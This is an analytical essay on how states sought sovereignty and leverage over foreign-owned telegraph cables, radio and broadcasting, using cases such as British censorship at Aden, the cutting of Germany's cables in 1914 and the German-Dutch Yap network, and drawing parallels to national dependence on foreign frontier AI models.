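# Telegraph, radio and broadcasting sovereignty, and its lessons for control of frontier AI

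## What do sovereignty and leverage over a communication system mean?

In late 1899, at the start of its war with the Boer republics, Britain banned coded telegrams to and from southern and eastern Africa and made all other telegrams pass a censor at Aden or Cape Town. The places affected included German and Portuguese colonies, according to a minister's list in Hansard (1900). On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned only on 1 July.

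This kind of dependence began with the submarine telegraph. Companies started laying undersea cables in the 1850s, and many countries soon relied on foreign-owned lines. The same dependence recurred with radio, broadcasting and communication satellites, and is now recurring with AI. Some governments responded by laying their own cables or refusing to let foreign ones land. Others took over radio stations, jammed foreign broadcasts or bought into satellite consortia. Governments are now turning to national computing centres and national AI models. They often defend such measures in the name of sovereignty, but the word covers several different things, and a state can have one without the others.

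### Sovereignty, continuity, denial and leverage

Legal sovereignty is the right to make the rules at home. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner separates two principles that are often both called sovereignty. International legal sovereignty concerns which states others recognise. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace of 1648, is a state's right to keep outside authority off its territory, and Krasner argues that rulers have treated it as far less binding than the first. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates telephone and radio traffic between countries, makes sovereignty over telecommunications explicit. Every member state may stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security, and may suspend international service altogether, "outgoing, incoming or in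 transit", provided that it notifies the other members.

These clauses descend from nineteenth-century telegraph treaties. Britain based its ban on Article 8 of one such treaty, the International Telegraph Convention. Germany belonged to the same convention and held the same right, but it had no cable station like Aden at which to use it.

Britain had denial power at Aden, the ability to cut others off from a system or to read their traffic. Continuity is the defensive ability to keep a service working when a foreign supplier or government refuses to provide it. A ministry has continuity if it runs an open-weight AI model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. Nobody abroad can revoke that model, and The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* argues that this gives China's developers of open models an opening. But running the model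 gives neither Anthropic nor the American government any reason to behave differently. For that, the ministry would need bargaining leverage, the ability to make a foreign controller change its terms or conduct by granting or withholding something the controller wants. The controller may be a company, the government with legal power over the company, or both, as in June 2026.

Recent writing on AI tends to treat sovereignty and leverage as the same thing. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and stresses that formal authority to regulate is not enough. That is right, and the definition suits a government drawing up a programme, but it is too broad for judging results. A country could do well on all eight of Belli's layers, from data and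 models to energy and cybersecurity, and still get no better terms from a foreign supplier.

The Spanish-American War of 1898 shows how much a legal right over a communication system can differ from actual control of it. A British official paper on cables in wartime, held by the Public Record Office, records the details. General Adolphus Greely, the US Army's Chief Signal Officer, prohibited Spanish messages, and messages useful to Spain, on the lines of companies connected with American territory. Two American companies, Western Union and the Commercial Cable Company, then refused to carry Spanish government telegrams across the Atlantic. The British and French companies read the order as covering only land-lines and the short cables that landed in the United States. They refused official Spanish telegrams to and from American towns but kept carrying others across the ocean, for example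 between Ireland and Newfoundland. Spain kept in touch with the West Indies through Halifax and Bermuda. The US government could have seized the British and French companies' American property or cut their cables in American waters, but it did neither and accepted their reading of the order.

The same war has an example of denial without leverage. American forces cut the Manila-Hong Kong cable in Manila Bay, which took the line away from Spain without any bargain with the cable's owners. The US Attorney-General reportedly rejected British companies' claims for compensation.

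### Four questions about any attempt at control

Whether a state's attempt at control gave it leverage turns on four questions:

1. Did the foreign controller change its conduct?
2. Was the change against its own preference?
3. Did something that the state could grant or withhold cause the change?
4. Did the gain survive a crisis, or a bypass (a new route or technology that lets one side do without the other)?

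We can ask these questions of the American order of 1898. The British and French companies changed their conduct at the American end of their lines. They probably did so unwillingly, since they read the order as narrowly as they could. The cause is also fairly clear. The companies had cable ends and landlines on American soil, and according to the British officials' paper, the American view was that a company with advantages from one country at war should not use them to help its enemy. The answer to the last question is no, because Spanish messages went by way of Canada and Bermuda throughout the war.

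The question about preference is the hardest to answer, because a company that lowers its rates under pressure looks the same from outside as one that lowers them because a rival has appeared. The best evidence is what the controller had refused before, what it wrote in private, and what terms it gave to states with nothing to withhold. Cause is also hard to establish, because concessions can have other sources. Foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026, but Anthropic credits a new safety filter and its work with the American government, and does not credit any foreign government.

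The test can miss cases in which a controller treats a country well because it expects trouble otherwise, since these leave no event for a historian to find. The test also measures only whether the foreign controller changed its behaviour, so a national cable or computing centre can fail it and still earn revenue, train engineers or guarantee continuity.

### Why some states hold the hubs

Britain could censor messages at Aden because they already passed through it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) builds a general theory on facts of this kind. It describes an economic network as a set of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. A few nodes have far more ties than the rest. Newcomers connect where most users already are, because a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. The operator of a central node also learns more from its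 traffic, which helps attract still more users. Businesses build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use the hubs on their territory for leverage.

One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from First National City Bank of New York. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through it, so a system built partly to avoid dependence had created a much larger one.

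A state with power over a hub can cut a user off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Denial power combines the two. Britain used both in the Aden censorship, stopping the coded telegrams and reading the others. According to the historian Jorma Ahvenainen, this gave Britain advance knowledge and made the other great powers consider what to learn from it.

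A state that has the hub also needs jurisdiction over it, and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could both watch SWIFT and cut users off from it. On the internet, they judged, the United States could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions for demanding that companies shut another country out. The legal condition can change quickly, however. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied existing export-control law to Anthropic's models, a use that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel.

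Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence is about states that hold network hubs. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) likewise defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a network position to gain a bargaining advantage over others. States without hubs appear mostly as targets, although Farrell and Newman accept that some can be disruptive, citing Germany's development of wireless in response to Britain's hold on the cables. They expect hubs to resist challengers in the short and medium term but leave the longer term open, so how long a bypass takes has to be judged from individual historical cases.

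Farrell and Newman also distinguish hub power from market power, which comes from the size of a country's market, and from bilateral dependence, in which a buyer relies on one seller and has no substitute. The distinction matters for AI because a government that queries a foreign model over the internet resembles a dependent buyer at least as much as a node in a network. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, nevertheless treats Fable 5 as a chokepoint and compares American control of it with Iran's position at the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison fairly describes the power to shut people out, but it is a weaker guide to how long that power lasts, because a model, unlike a strait, can face new rivals.

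### Cables, frequencies and broadcasts

Where a state can cut or monitor communications depends on how the system is built. A submarine telegraph cable was an insulated copper wire, armoured with iron, laid along the sea floor between two shore stations. The signal weakened with distance, so long routes were divided by relay stations on coasts and islands, where clerks or instruments received each message and sent it on. Each relay put the message within reach of whoever controlled the station's territory. A clerk could copy a coded telegram without understanding it, so a censor who wanted to know the contents had to forbid codes. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *The Telegraph Censorship*, telegraph offices in Cape Colony were refusing coded telegrams by 21 November 1899. A state can also refuse a cable a landing right, the permission to come ashore. Fibre-optic cables follow much of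 the same geography, and by Farrell and Newman's figures, roughly 300 of them carry 97 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic.

Radio needs no wires or cable landing sites. A transmitter sends out waves at a chosen frequency, and a receiver tunes to it. Everyone within range shares the same spectrum, and two stations on one frequency can drown each other out. The ITU constitution therefore classes frequencies and satellite orbits as limited natural resources, specifically including the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite keeps pace with the earth's rotation. It also obliges member states to prevent harmful interference with one another's services. A state can license or close the transmitters on its own soil, but it needs its neighbours' cooperation to keep its own signals clear.

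A receiving state has even less leverage over broadcasting. One transmitter can reach anyone with a receiver, and a shortwave signal can cross a continent. No cable comes ashore and no local company handles the message, so the state has no licence to refuse. It can ban receivers, protest to the other government, or jam the station by transmitting noise on its frequency.

### How an AI model reaches its user

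A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes at the end of a longer chain that starts with chips. American firms design most of the advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI*. The factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the most advanced of these come from one Dutch company, ASML. Data centres then house the chips in large numbers. The industry calls the chips and data centres together compute. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the compute behind frontier systems. They call these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states.

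Next, the developer trains the model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This is the expensive step, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that its cost at the leading edge grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. The finished numbers, called weights or parameters, are stored in a file that can be very large. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone who has the file and enough compute can run the model. Running it is called inference, and each query takes additional compute.

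Most users never hold the weights. They send queries to a data centre that the developer or a cloud company operates, and it sends back answers. This makes both of Farrell and Newman's effects possible, because the developer can refuse service and the queries pass through machines under its control. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps the data of Fable customers for 30 days to detect and study attacks. This is a sensible security measure, but it also gives a company under American jurisdiction a store of foreign traffic.

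Downloading a model's weights removes both effects for that model, but the state still needs chips and will eventually want a newer model. Keeping data at home gives the state less control than it seems to, because, as Singh and Sengupta note, a law can require data to stay in the country while a foreign company still manages them. They add that routine updates can reintroduce foreign dependence into a system that began as a national one.

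### What a handful of cases can support

There are only a few large episodes in which states tried to gain control over foreign communication systems, and they are not a statistical sample. They are also not independent, because Britain was central to several of them and governments applied lessons from one dispute to the next, as Germany did from cables to wireless. Open disputes also leave more archival records than quiet accommodations do. Farrell and Newman called their own two-case study a "plausibility probe", and the evidence here supports about that strong a claim.

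A few cases can be enough to refute a general claim. One state that owned its cable and still lost service disproves the claim that ownership guarantees continuity. Close dating also helps to identify causes. If a company refuses for years and then gives way within weeks of losing a licence, it is hard to doubt that the loss was the cause, however small the sample. But no tally of successes and failures will give the odds that India or Brazil gets better terms from an AI developer.

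A short essay by Reddy on British cables and AI attributes British power to control of scarce things that every cable needed, such as relay stations, landing rights and repair capacity, and its decline to radio and rival routes. Reddy concludes that countries should reduce their dependence on any single hub. The account of the cables is plausible, but the advice rests on one network and one world war. It needs some evidence that states which built a second route were treated better than states which did not.

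## How did Britain control the world's telegraph cables, and what did it gain?

For most of the nineteenth century, anyone who wanted a telegraph cable had to order it from London. Reddy's list of scarce things (relay stations, landing rights, repair capacity) is a fair picture of what Britain held by 1900, but it omits manufacturing.

### What Britain held

A copper wire in seawater leaks current unless it is insulated, and the insulator that worked was gutta-percha, the hardened sap of trees from the Malay archipelago. Heat softens it enough for a machine to press it round a wire, and it lasts for decades on a cold sea floor. Collectors usually felled the tree to get the sap, so supply could not grow quickly. Much of the trade ran through British Singapore. Britain's reach into Southeast Asia guaranteed its firms cheap access, according to Müller and Tworek's *'The telegraph and the bank'*.

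Until the 1890s, factories on the Thames made almost all of the world's submarine cable, and other countries often imported the technicians and operators along with it. Skill was part of Britain's advantage. In Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves*, the historian Bruce Hunt explains that cable work depended on precise electrical measurement, whereas overhead lines ran well enough on rough methods. Germany had a competitive cable industry by about 1900, so an industrial state could stop depending on British cable, but most states never did. Müller and Tworek report that a single London firm, Telcon, still made the great majority of the world's submarine cables in 1931.

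Laying and repairing cables takes special ships, with tanks for the coiled line and grapnels for hauling a broken one up from the seabed. Britain had about 24 of the world's 30 cable ships in 1896. These ships could also cut cables, so a country without them needed help to repair its own lines and had little ability to cut anyone else's.

The largest operator was the Eastern group, a set of companies that John Pender, a Manchester cotton merchant, put together from 1868 onwards. By 1898 it owned more than 50,000 miles of cable, about a third of the world total, and carried some two million messages a year. It held the whole route from Britain to India and Australasia and nearly all the lines from Britain to Central and South America. A pool led by the Anglo-American Telegraph Company ran the North Atlantic, and the Danish-based Great Northern Telegraph Company reached Shanghai by way of Russia.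 These groups had divided the world between them, and newcomers tended to end up joining the arrangement. Julius Reuter, the founder of the news agency, helped launch a French Atlantic cable in 1868 because he wanted lower rates, but soon after it opened it had to reach an agreement with Anglo-American.

Pender's cables landed mostly on British soil, at Gibraltar, Malta, Aden, Bombay and Singapore. The Royal Navy could protect these stations and reach other countries' cables. This advantage outlasted Britain's hold on cable manufacturing, because a rival could build a factory but could not get a site like Aden without a colony or a war.

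British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's cables by length in 1892 and still about 43 per cent in 1923, but length doesn't measure how much traffic the cables carried. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) uses a database of every known international cable since 1850 to estimate that 65 per cent of telegraph messages in 1900 went through British-controlled cables. This suggests that British cable staff could have read most international telegrams.

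### How the government steered private companies

Very little of this cable network belonged to the state. According to a late-nineteenth-century survey reprinted in Chest of Books' *The Telegraphic Communication Between Great Britain Europe America*, the governments of Britain, India and the colonies owned 216 cables totalling 3,811 miles, while the Anglo-American company alone had 10,196 miles. Britain had nationalised its inland telegraphs under an act of 1868 but left submarine cables to private firms, and the payout gave investors money to put into them.

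The government subsidised some of the routes it wanted, at first badly. It guaranteed shareholders' returns on a Red Sea cable laid in 1859, and when the cable failed, the Treasury had to keep paying for decades. Later subsidies achieved more. News of the British defeat at Isandlwana in January 1879 took nearly three weeks to reach London, and later that year Britain and its South African colonies subsidised an Eastern cable down the east coast of Africa.

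Landing licences let the government impose conditions on companies that took no subsidy. Licences and subsidy contracts typically required companies to give official telegrams priority, employ British staff at their stations, and let the government take over the line in war. Companies accepted such terms because a licence also protected them from competition. Governments usually granted a monopoly for twenty to thirty years, and Newfoundland gave the promoters of the first Atlantic cable fifty. The Telegraph Act of 1863 also allowed a Secretary of State to take control of a company's telegraphs in an emergency.

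The system cost the Treasury little, and it left the companies free to turn down unprofitable routes. James Anderson, who managed the Eastern group, refused the Pacific route because he saw no business in stretches of ocean without "even a sandbank on which to catch fish".

### The All Red Line

Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer, had campaigned for a Pacific cable since the 1870s. Telegrams from Canada to Australia had to go through Europe at an exorbitant rate. Canadian politicians wanted trade with the other colonies, while strategists in London wanted a line round the world that touched only British territory. People called it the All Red Line because British maps showed the empire in red.

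Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand shared the cost of the Pacific cable, which completed Britain's imperial network. Britain and Canada each paid five eighteenths, Australia six and New Zealand two, so Britain held a minority share. A ship began laying the cable from Bamfield, on Vancouver Island, on 18 September 1902 and reached Fanning Island, 3,459 nautical miles away, on 6 October. The whole route opened on 31 October, according to *St. Helena connected by Cable to Cape Town, November 1899* (2011), a local history. Müller and Tworek write that traffic on the cable, and on the American Pacific cable of the same years, never came close to covering the initial cost.

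The network was meant to be redundant. In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the prime minister on strategy, worked out how many cables an enemy would have to cut to isolate each part of the empire. *British cable telegraphy in World War One*, by Bruton, gives the results as 49 for Britain, 15 for Canada and 5 for South Africa. British companies also owned most of the repair equipment, so an enemy would have had to keep cutting cables as they were repaired. But the committee counted routes, not how much traffic they could carry. If the empire had lost forty cables, it would still have been connected, but most of its messages would have been delayed.

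### Censorship, 1898 to 1902

Britain first used this position against another great power on land, in 1898, when British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile and each claimed the territory. Kitchener, the British commander, had a telegraph line to London through Khartoum and Cairo. Marchand, his French counterpart, relied on couriers, and the British refused to let him use their line. Porcellacchia and colleagues follow the historian Daniel Headrick, who argues that Kitchener sent back a selectively gloomy account of Marchand's position, and that the French government believed it and became more willing to withdraw. France was also weaker at sea and at Fashoda, so the telegraph only partly explains the withdrawal.

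The Boer War ban on codes, which began in October 1899, went further because it also affected people outside the conflict. According to Porcellacchia and colleagues, it also covered foreign-language messages south of Aden, which had to pass through London to be approved or cut. Britain wanted to stop independent war reporting and hinder contact between the Boers and their sympathisers in Europe. France and Germany had trouble reaching their own African colonies. Merchants suffered too, because they routinely used codes to save money. In one commercial code, the single word ELGIN assured a customer that every article shipped was of good quality. Cable companies had long resented these savings, and the ban may have raised what they earned per message.

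France and Germany protested formally, but they had little to threaten in return because they had no comparable route to southern Africa that avoided British companies. Britain, meanwhile, was adding a route of its own, with a cable laid from Cape Town to St Helena in November 1899. This was the most complete form of denial, in the sense used for Spain and the United States in 1898, because users could neither avoid the censor nor offer him anything.

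### The cutting of Germany's cables

After the Boer War, British officials planned for a larger enemy. A 1904 memorandum covered protecting British cables and destroying an enemy's, and a 1911 report set out how to isolate a rival power and read its messages. Early on 5 August 1914, a few hours after Britain entered the First World War, the cable ship Alert began to carry out the plan by hauling up and cutting the German lines that ran through the English Channel towards Brest, Vigo, Tenerife and the Azores. The Azores line led on to New York. The British later also cut rerouted German connections in the Atlantic and put the station on the Pacific island of Yap out of action.

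Both sides chose their targets with care. Porcellacchia and colleagues collected 67 verified incidents of cable sabotage from the First World War and 61 from the Second, then examined which British and German cables the enemy had cut in European waters and the North Atlantic. The enemy was more likely to cut cables that carried a larger estimated share of a country's traffic. For German cables, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of being cut, to more than double the usual rate. Longer cables were also at more risk. The correlation with traffic cannot show what the planners had in mind, but it fits the documents.

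Germany retaliated by cutting the Baltic cables that linked Britain and France with Russia. In September 1914 the cruiser Nürnberg approached Fanning Island under a French flag, wrecked the station and cut the Pacific cable, which was working again within two weeks. In November a German landing party reached the Cocos Islands station in the Indian Ocean, but the staff had prepared a fake cable, and the Germans cut that one. Bruton concludes that the All Red Line stayed essentially uninterrupted throughout the war, which is a little generous given the break at Fanning Island. Still, no raid came close to isolating Britain, while a single ship had in one night left Germany dependent on radio and on cables owned by others.

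### How Britain read the Zimmermann telegram

Both substitutes, radio and neutral cables, exposed German secrets to the British. Anyone with a receiver could pick up a radio message, and neutral cables to America commonly passed through Britain. British intelligence copied telegrams at relay stations and at landing sites such as Porthcurno in Cornwall, and Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking unit, worked on the coded ones.

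In January 1917 President Woodrow Wilson was trying to mediate a peace. To help the talks, he let German diplomats send coded messages over the State Department's line, which ran from Berlin through Copenhagen and London to Washington. On 16 January Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, instead used the line to send the German ambassador in Washington an offer to pass on to Mexico. Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. If the United States then entered the war, Germany wanted Mexico to fight on its side in return for money and the promise of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

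Room 40 had a partial reading the next day, but publishing it would have revealed to the Germans that Britain had broken their code and to the Americans that Britain was reading their diplomatic line. Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, solved this by getting a second copy. The German ambassador in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, in an older code that Room 40 knew better, and a British agent obtained that copy from the telegraph office in Mexico. It gave Hall a fuller text and made the leak appear to have happened in the Americas.

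The Foreign Secretary, Arthur Balfour, gave the text to the American ambassador in London on 23 February. American newspapers printed it on 1 March, and two days later Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine. The United States declared war on 6 April. How much the telegram mattered is still debated. It caused an outcry and probably brought the decision forward, but Wilson might well have gone to war without it. He had already broken off relations with Germany over the submarines, which sank several American ships in March.

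Germany had tried to get around British control of the cables by using the line of a neutral country that had its own reasons to protect the line. The attempt failed because the line still crossed British soil.

### Strategy or profit?

Historians disagree about whether this power was mainly imperial or commercial. Paul Kennedy, in a 1971 article, and Headrick, in *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), emphasise strategy and empire. Headrick argues that the wars of 1898 and 1899 showed other nations how far their communications "depended on the goodwill of Great Britain". Dwayne Winseck and Robert Pike, in *Communication and Empire* (2007), examine who owned the companies and find international investors who divided markets among themselves. Müller and Tworek take a similar view, arguing that cable companies served imperial aims only as far as it was profitable.

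The American Pacific cable is the best evidence for the cartel, because its ownership is hard to explain by rivalry between empires. In 1899 President McKinley asked Congress for a line "wholly under the control of the United States", and the Commercial Pacific Cable Company, American in name, laid the cable. It could not land in Southeast Asia without the companies that already held the rights there, so it made a private deal in which the British Eastern group took 50 per cent of the company and the Danish Great Northern took 25. The partners destroyed every copy of the contract but one, which they kept in London in a box with six locks. The American government found out in 1921.

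The cartel explains where most cables went, what they charged, and why British firms willingly sold service to Britain's rivals. It does not explain why four governments built a Pacific line that the industry had refused to build, or how a private network came to be used for censorship within weeks in 1899. Strategy explains both, but it makes the earlier network look more planned than it was. Müller and Tworek's chronology settles part of the disagreement by showing that trade was the main motive for laying cables until the 1890s, when states began to lay them for military and imperial reasons.

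The rest of the disagreement matters less from a foreign government's point of view. A government that wanted cheaper telegrams had to deal with the companies, which cared about revenue and about landing rights that other states could grant. In a war, it depended on the British cabinet to let its messages through, and the cabinet cared about neither. A concession from the companies was therefore useful in peacetime but did not guarantee access in wartime, when the cables mattered most.

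### Costs and limits

Britain spent money on subsidies and unprofitable cables to hold its position, but using that position hurt it more, because other countries responded by building their own cables. According to Porcellacchia and colleagues, traders and governments saw the network as largely commercial until 1898, but over the next two years it became a political matter. Countries other than Britain had laid few cables before 1899, at irregular intervals. Their construction then rose quickly and stayed high for a decade, with a growing share on routes where British firms had owned more than two-thirds of the cable. In 1899 the French ministers of war, the navy and the colonies backed a resolution before the Chamber of Deputies that described independent telegraphic communications as necessary for a great country. Germany, partly in alliance with the Dutch, built the most ambitious alternative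 to the British network.

The United States would have wanted a Pacific cable whatever Britain did, because it had acquired the Philippines, Hawaii and Guam in 1898. Wider evidence does suggest, though, that countries build cables to protect themselves against dependence on a rival's network. Porcellacchia and colleagues compared new cable with the number of military threats in the world across twelve cable-owning powers from 1850 to 2025, leaving out Britain and then the United States while each dominated the network. A rise of one standard deviation in threats was associated with about 47 per cent more building by countries on good terms with the dominant power, and about 122 per cent more by countries on bad terms. Most of those threats had nothing to do with telegraphs, so the result reflects a general habit of self-protection more than a reaction to any single act of censorship.

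Cutting an enemy's cables also made it harder to read its messages, because a government loses the messages on any line it cuts. Britain cut Germany's cables in 1914 and still read German messages, but this depended on neutral lines that happened to cross Britain and on Germany's trust in codes that Room 40 had broken. It also depended on the United States tolerating the interception, so Hall took great care over his cover story.

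The war eventually strained the network. German submarines began to cut cables and threaten repair ships, and commercial, diplomatic and military telegrams competed for the remaining Atlantic capacity. The historian Jonathan Winkler argues that this experience pushed the United States to invest heavily in its own cables and radio.

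## Did building their own cables free other states from Britain?

The Netherlands had tried to do without British cables long before the Boer War. Its colonial telegraph service, founded on Java in 1855, wanted a sea link to Singapore and tried from 1858 to 1870 to build its own lines. These failed, according to the historian Fons Borm, and telegrams between the Netherlands and Java came to depend on the Eastern group.

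*De adoptie van de telegrafie in Nederland en Nederlands-Indië, 1845-1914*, Borm's 2026 dissertation, puts intercontinental messages at only 2 per cent of Dutch telegraph traffic. But it also estimates that by 1913 telegraphy of all kinds had become a precondition for 30 to 35 per cent of economic output in the Dutch East Indies. Dutch governments tolerated their dependence on Eastern's cables while the company gave everyone free and equal access, but the British censorship that began on 14 October 1899 ended their trust in it.

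### A way round through Yap

Merchants from Amsterdam and Rotterdam formed a committee to lay an independent line. The Netherlands could not pay for the line alone, so the committee approached Germany, which wanted telegraph links to its own Pacific colonies. The Dutch government also negotiated with France, because relying only on Germany might compromise Dutch neutrality. On 24 July 1901 the Dutch government signed a treaty with Germany that led to the creation of the German-Dutch Telegraph Company.

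The company's three cables met on Yap, an island in the Carolines that Germany had bought from Spain in 1899. One ran to Menado on Celebes, where it joined the Dutch colonial network. Another ran to Guam, on the American Pacific cable, and the third to Shanghai, where Danish and Russian lines led to Europe. The whole network, about 3,418 nautical miles long, opened on 1 November 1905.

Ahvenainen (1981), in *The Far Eastern Telegraphs*, finds no commercial case for the project, since the line through India was the most direct. The Dutch foreign minister, Melvil van Lynden, defended it in 1902 as insurance, arguing that a country that had to use foreign cables should use those of as many countries as possible.

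The insurance was cheap for the Dutch. The two governments promised 1.4 million marks a year under the treaty, and Germany added 500,000 in 1904. The Netherlands paid 375,000, about a fifth of the total. In return the governments took back 90 per cent of the company's cable receipts. The annual report of the Deutsch-Niederländische Telegraphengesellschaft, *Geschäftsbericht sowie Bilanz nebst Gewinn- und Verlustrechnung* (1906), forecast receipts of a million marks for 1906, which would have left the governments paying a million marks net.

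### Joining the cartel

Landing a cable on Yap was simple for Germany. Spain had granted Eastern's Asian company a thirty-year monopoly there, but in July 1902 the German foreign ministry told the company that it could not stop a German cable from landing on German territory. The rest of the route was harder because it ran into lines that Eastern and its partners already controlled.

Negotiations opened in September 1902, with the younger John Pender, of the Eastern group, in the chair. Emil Guilleaume, whose cable firm Felten & Guilleaume led the German side, wanted telegrams between Europe and the Far East to cost the same through America as through India. Customers could then avoid British and Russian lines without paying more. According to Ahvenainen, Guilleaume's only leverage was a threat to extend the new network gradually until it reached Europe.

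On 26 June 1904 the parties signed seventeen agreements, memoranda and letters, some of them top secret. A telegram from Europe to the Dutch East Indies cost 5 francs a word through India and 6.90 through America, so Guilleaume did not get his main demand. No party could cut its rates or make a deal with a competing line. The German-Dutch company also relied on other cartel members, with Great Northern repairing its cables for £10,000 a year and the Commercial Pacific company operating its station on Guam.

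Guilleaume did win a lower rate on the Siberian route for German and Dutch senders. They paid 5 francs a word, the same as through India, while other Europeans paid 8.90. They could now avoid British lines at no extra cost, although they then depended on Russia and Great Northern. Of the 5 francs, the German-Dutch company earned 0.14 and Commercial Pacific received 1.43, even though the message did not have to travel over Commercial Pacific's cables. Dutch merchants were disappointed and felt that the new line had lost its value.

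Eastern secretly owned half of Commercial Pacific, so the route designed to avoid Britain joined a line that was half British-owned. In 1909 the German cable writer Thurn was still telling readers that the American cable had ended British domination. Secrecy also let the Dutch colonial minister maintain that the German-Dutch company had broken the British monopoly. The secrecy presumably helped in Washington too, because the United States had allowed the company to land at Guam on condition that it took no part in tariff agreements.

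On 7 October 1914 Japanese troops occupied Yap and the company's service stopped. *Elektrotechnische Fabriken, Elektricitätswerke und Hilfsgeschäfte*, a section of a German company handbook, reports that the cables were still in good condition apart from one break. The Netherlands was neutral, but its alternative to the British network ran through the territory of Germany, which was at war with Britain and Japan. Van Lynden's principle of using many countries' lines was sound, but the German-Dutch network gave the Dutch one new hub, which they did not control.

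### Germany's cables to the Americas

In early 1899 Germany had no submarine cable factory and no cable-laying ship, and its only long cable ran to Vigo in Spain. That year Felten & Guilleaume set up the German Atlantic Telegraph Company to reach New York through the Azores. *Telegraphen-Gesellschaften*, a chapter of a German investors' handbook from shortly before the war, gives the terms of the company's agreement with the state. The state would pay the company 1.4 million marks a year for forty years. In turn, the state would take the first 1.7 million marks of yearly receipts from traffic between Germany and North America, so it would recover its whole subsidy if the cable was busy enough. The post office had to approve the company's contracts with foreign governments and telegraph firms.

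Telcon, the London manufacturer, made the first cable, which opened in August 1900. A new German company, Norddeutsche Seekabelwerke at Nordenham, made and laid the second for 20.1 million marks. It opened in June 1904, and the state also paid a yearly sum that rose to 1.71 million marks. A third line, completed in March 1911, ran about 5,000 nautical miles from Borkum, off the German coast, through Tenerife and Monrovia in Liberia to Pernambuco in Brazil. The state promised just over 3 million marks a year for it. With the Pacific subsidy, Germany's yearly commitments came to about 7.6 million marks, before its share of the receipts.

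These lines did well in peacetime. The Atlantic company's dividend rose from 4.5 per cent in 1901 to 7.5 per cent in 1912. An extension of the South American line reached Togo and Cameroon in January 1913 and made telegrams there considerably cheaper. According to the *Telegraphen-Gesellschaften* chapter, an interruption of traffic between Germany and America was "no longer to be feared" after the second Atlantic cable.

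In August 1914 one British ship cut Germany's lines in a few hours. The second Atlantic cable had followed the same route as the first, so it was a good backup if one cable broke but gave very little protection against a navy. Both sides had known this in principle. Friedewald (2001) explains in *Funkentelegrafie und deutsche Kolonien* that German cables passed strategic points controlled by other powers, and that there was no doubt an enemy would cut them in a war.

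The same cables could therefore succeed for a decade and then fail overnight in a war. In peacetime, a newcomer could threaten the Eastern companies' revenue, which gave them a reason to offer it a share of the business. That threat mattered little to a British cabinet at war, and an extra line then helped only if the Royal Navy could not reach it.

Germany's enemies reused its cables. The Atlantic Cable website's *German Cable Companies* records that in 1917 the British diverted the European half of the 1900 cable to Porthcurno, Cornwall, and the American half of the second cable to Halifax, Canada. France took over part of the South American line. Germany again had to rely on foreign cables to reach the United States until 1926, when it opened a new line to the Azores.

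Germany did keep the ability to make cable. The Nordenham factory had sold cable to the Danish Great Northern in 1907 and to an American company in 1912, and it made the 1926 line.

### France buys a concession

As well as laying new cables, the French government bought a British firm, the South American Cable Company, in November 1901. The firm held an unused exclusive right to lay a cable between Africa and Brazil. At first France used this right to stop Germany from building the last section of its South American line, from Monrovia to Pernambuco. In 1910 France gave up the monopoly, and the company came to terms with the Germans.

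The Atlantic Cable website describes this change of mind as puzzling. A document in Kunert (1962), *Telegraphen-Seekabel*, a history of German cables, may explain it. The document concerns a German state subsidy for cables linking Monrovia with Conakry and Grand Bassam, two ports in French West Africa. A German ship laid those cables for the French post office. This looks like an exchange in which Germany helped connect French colonies and France allowed a German cable to Brazil, although the subsidy alone does not prove it.

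If so, France got more from a right it could withhold than the Dutch got from a network they helped pay for. But the concession came from Germany, not Britain. The French programme was never tested in a conflict with Britain, as French ministers had in mind in 1899, because the two countries were allies in 1914.

### Did the rival cables hold down British prices?

A defender of these programmes could reply that they mainly kept prices down. Eastern might have charged much more without the German and Dutch cables. If so, every user benefited, including people who never sent a message through Yap.

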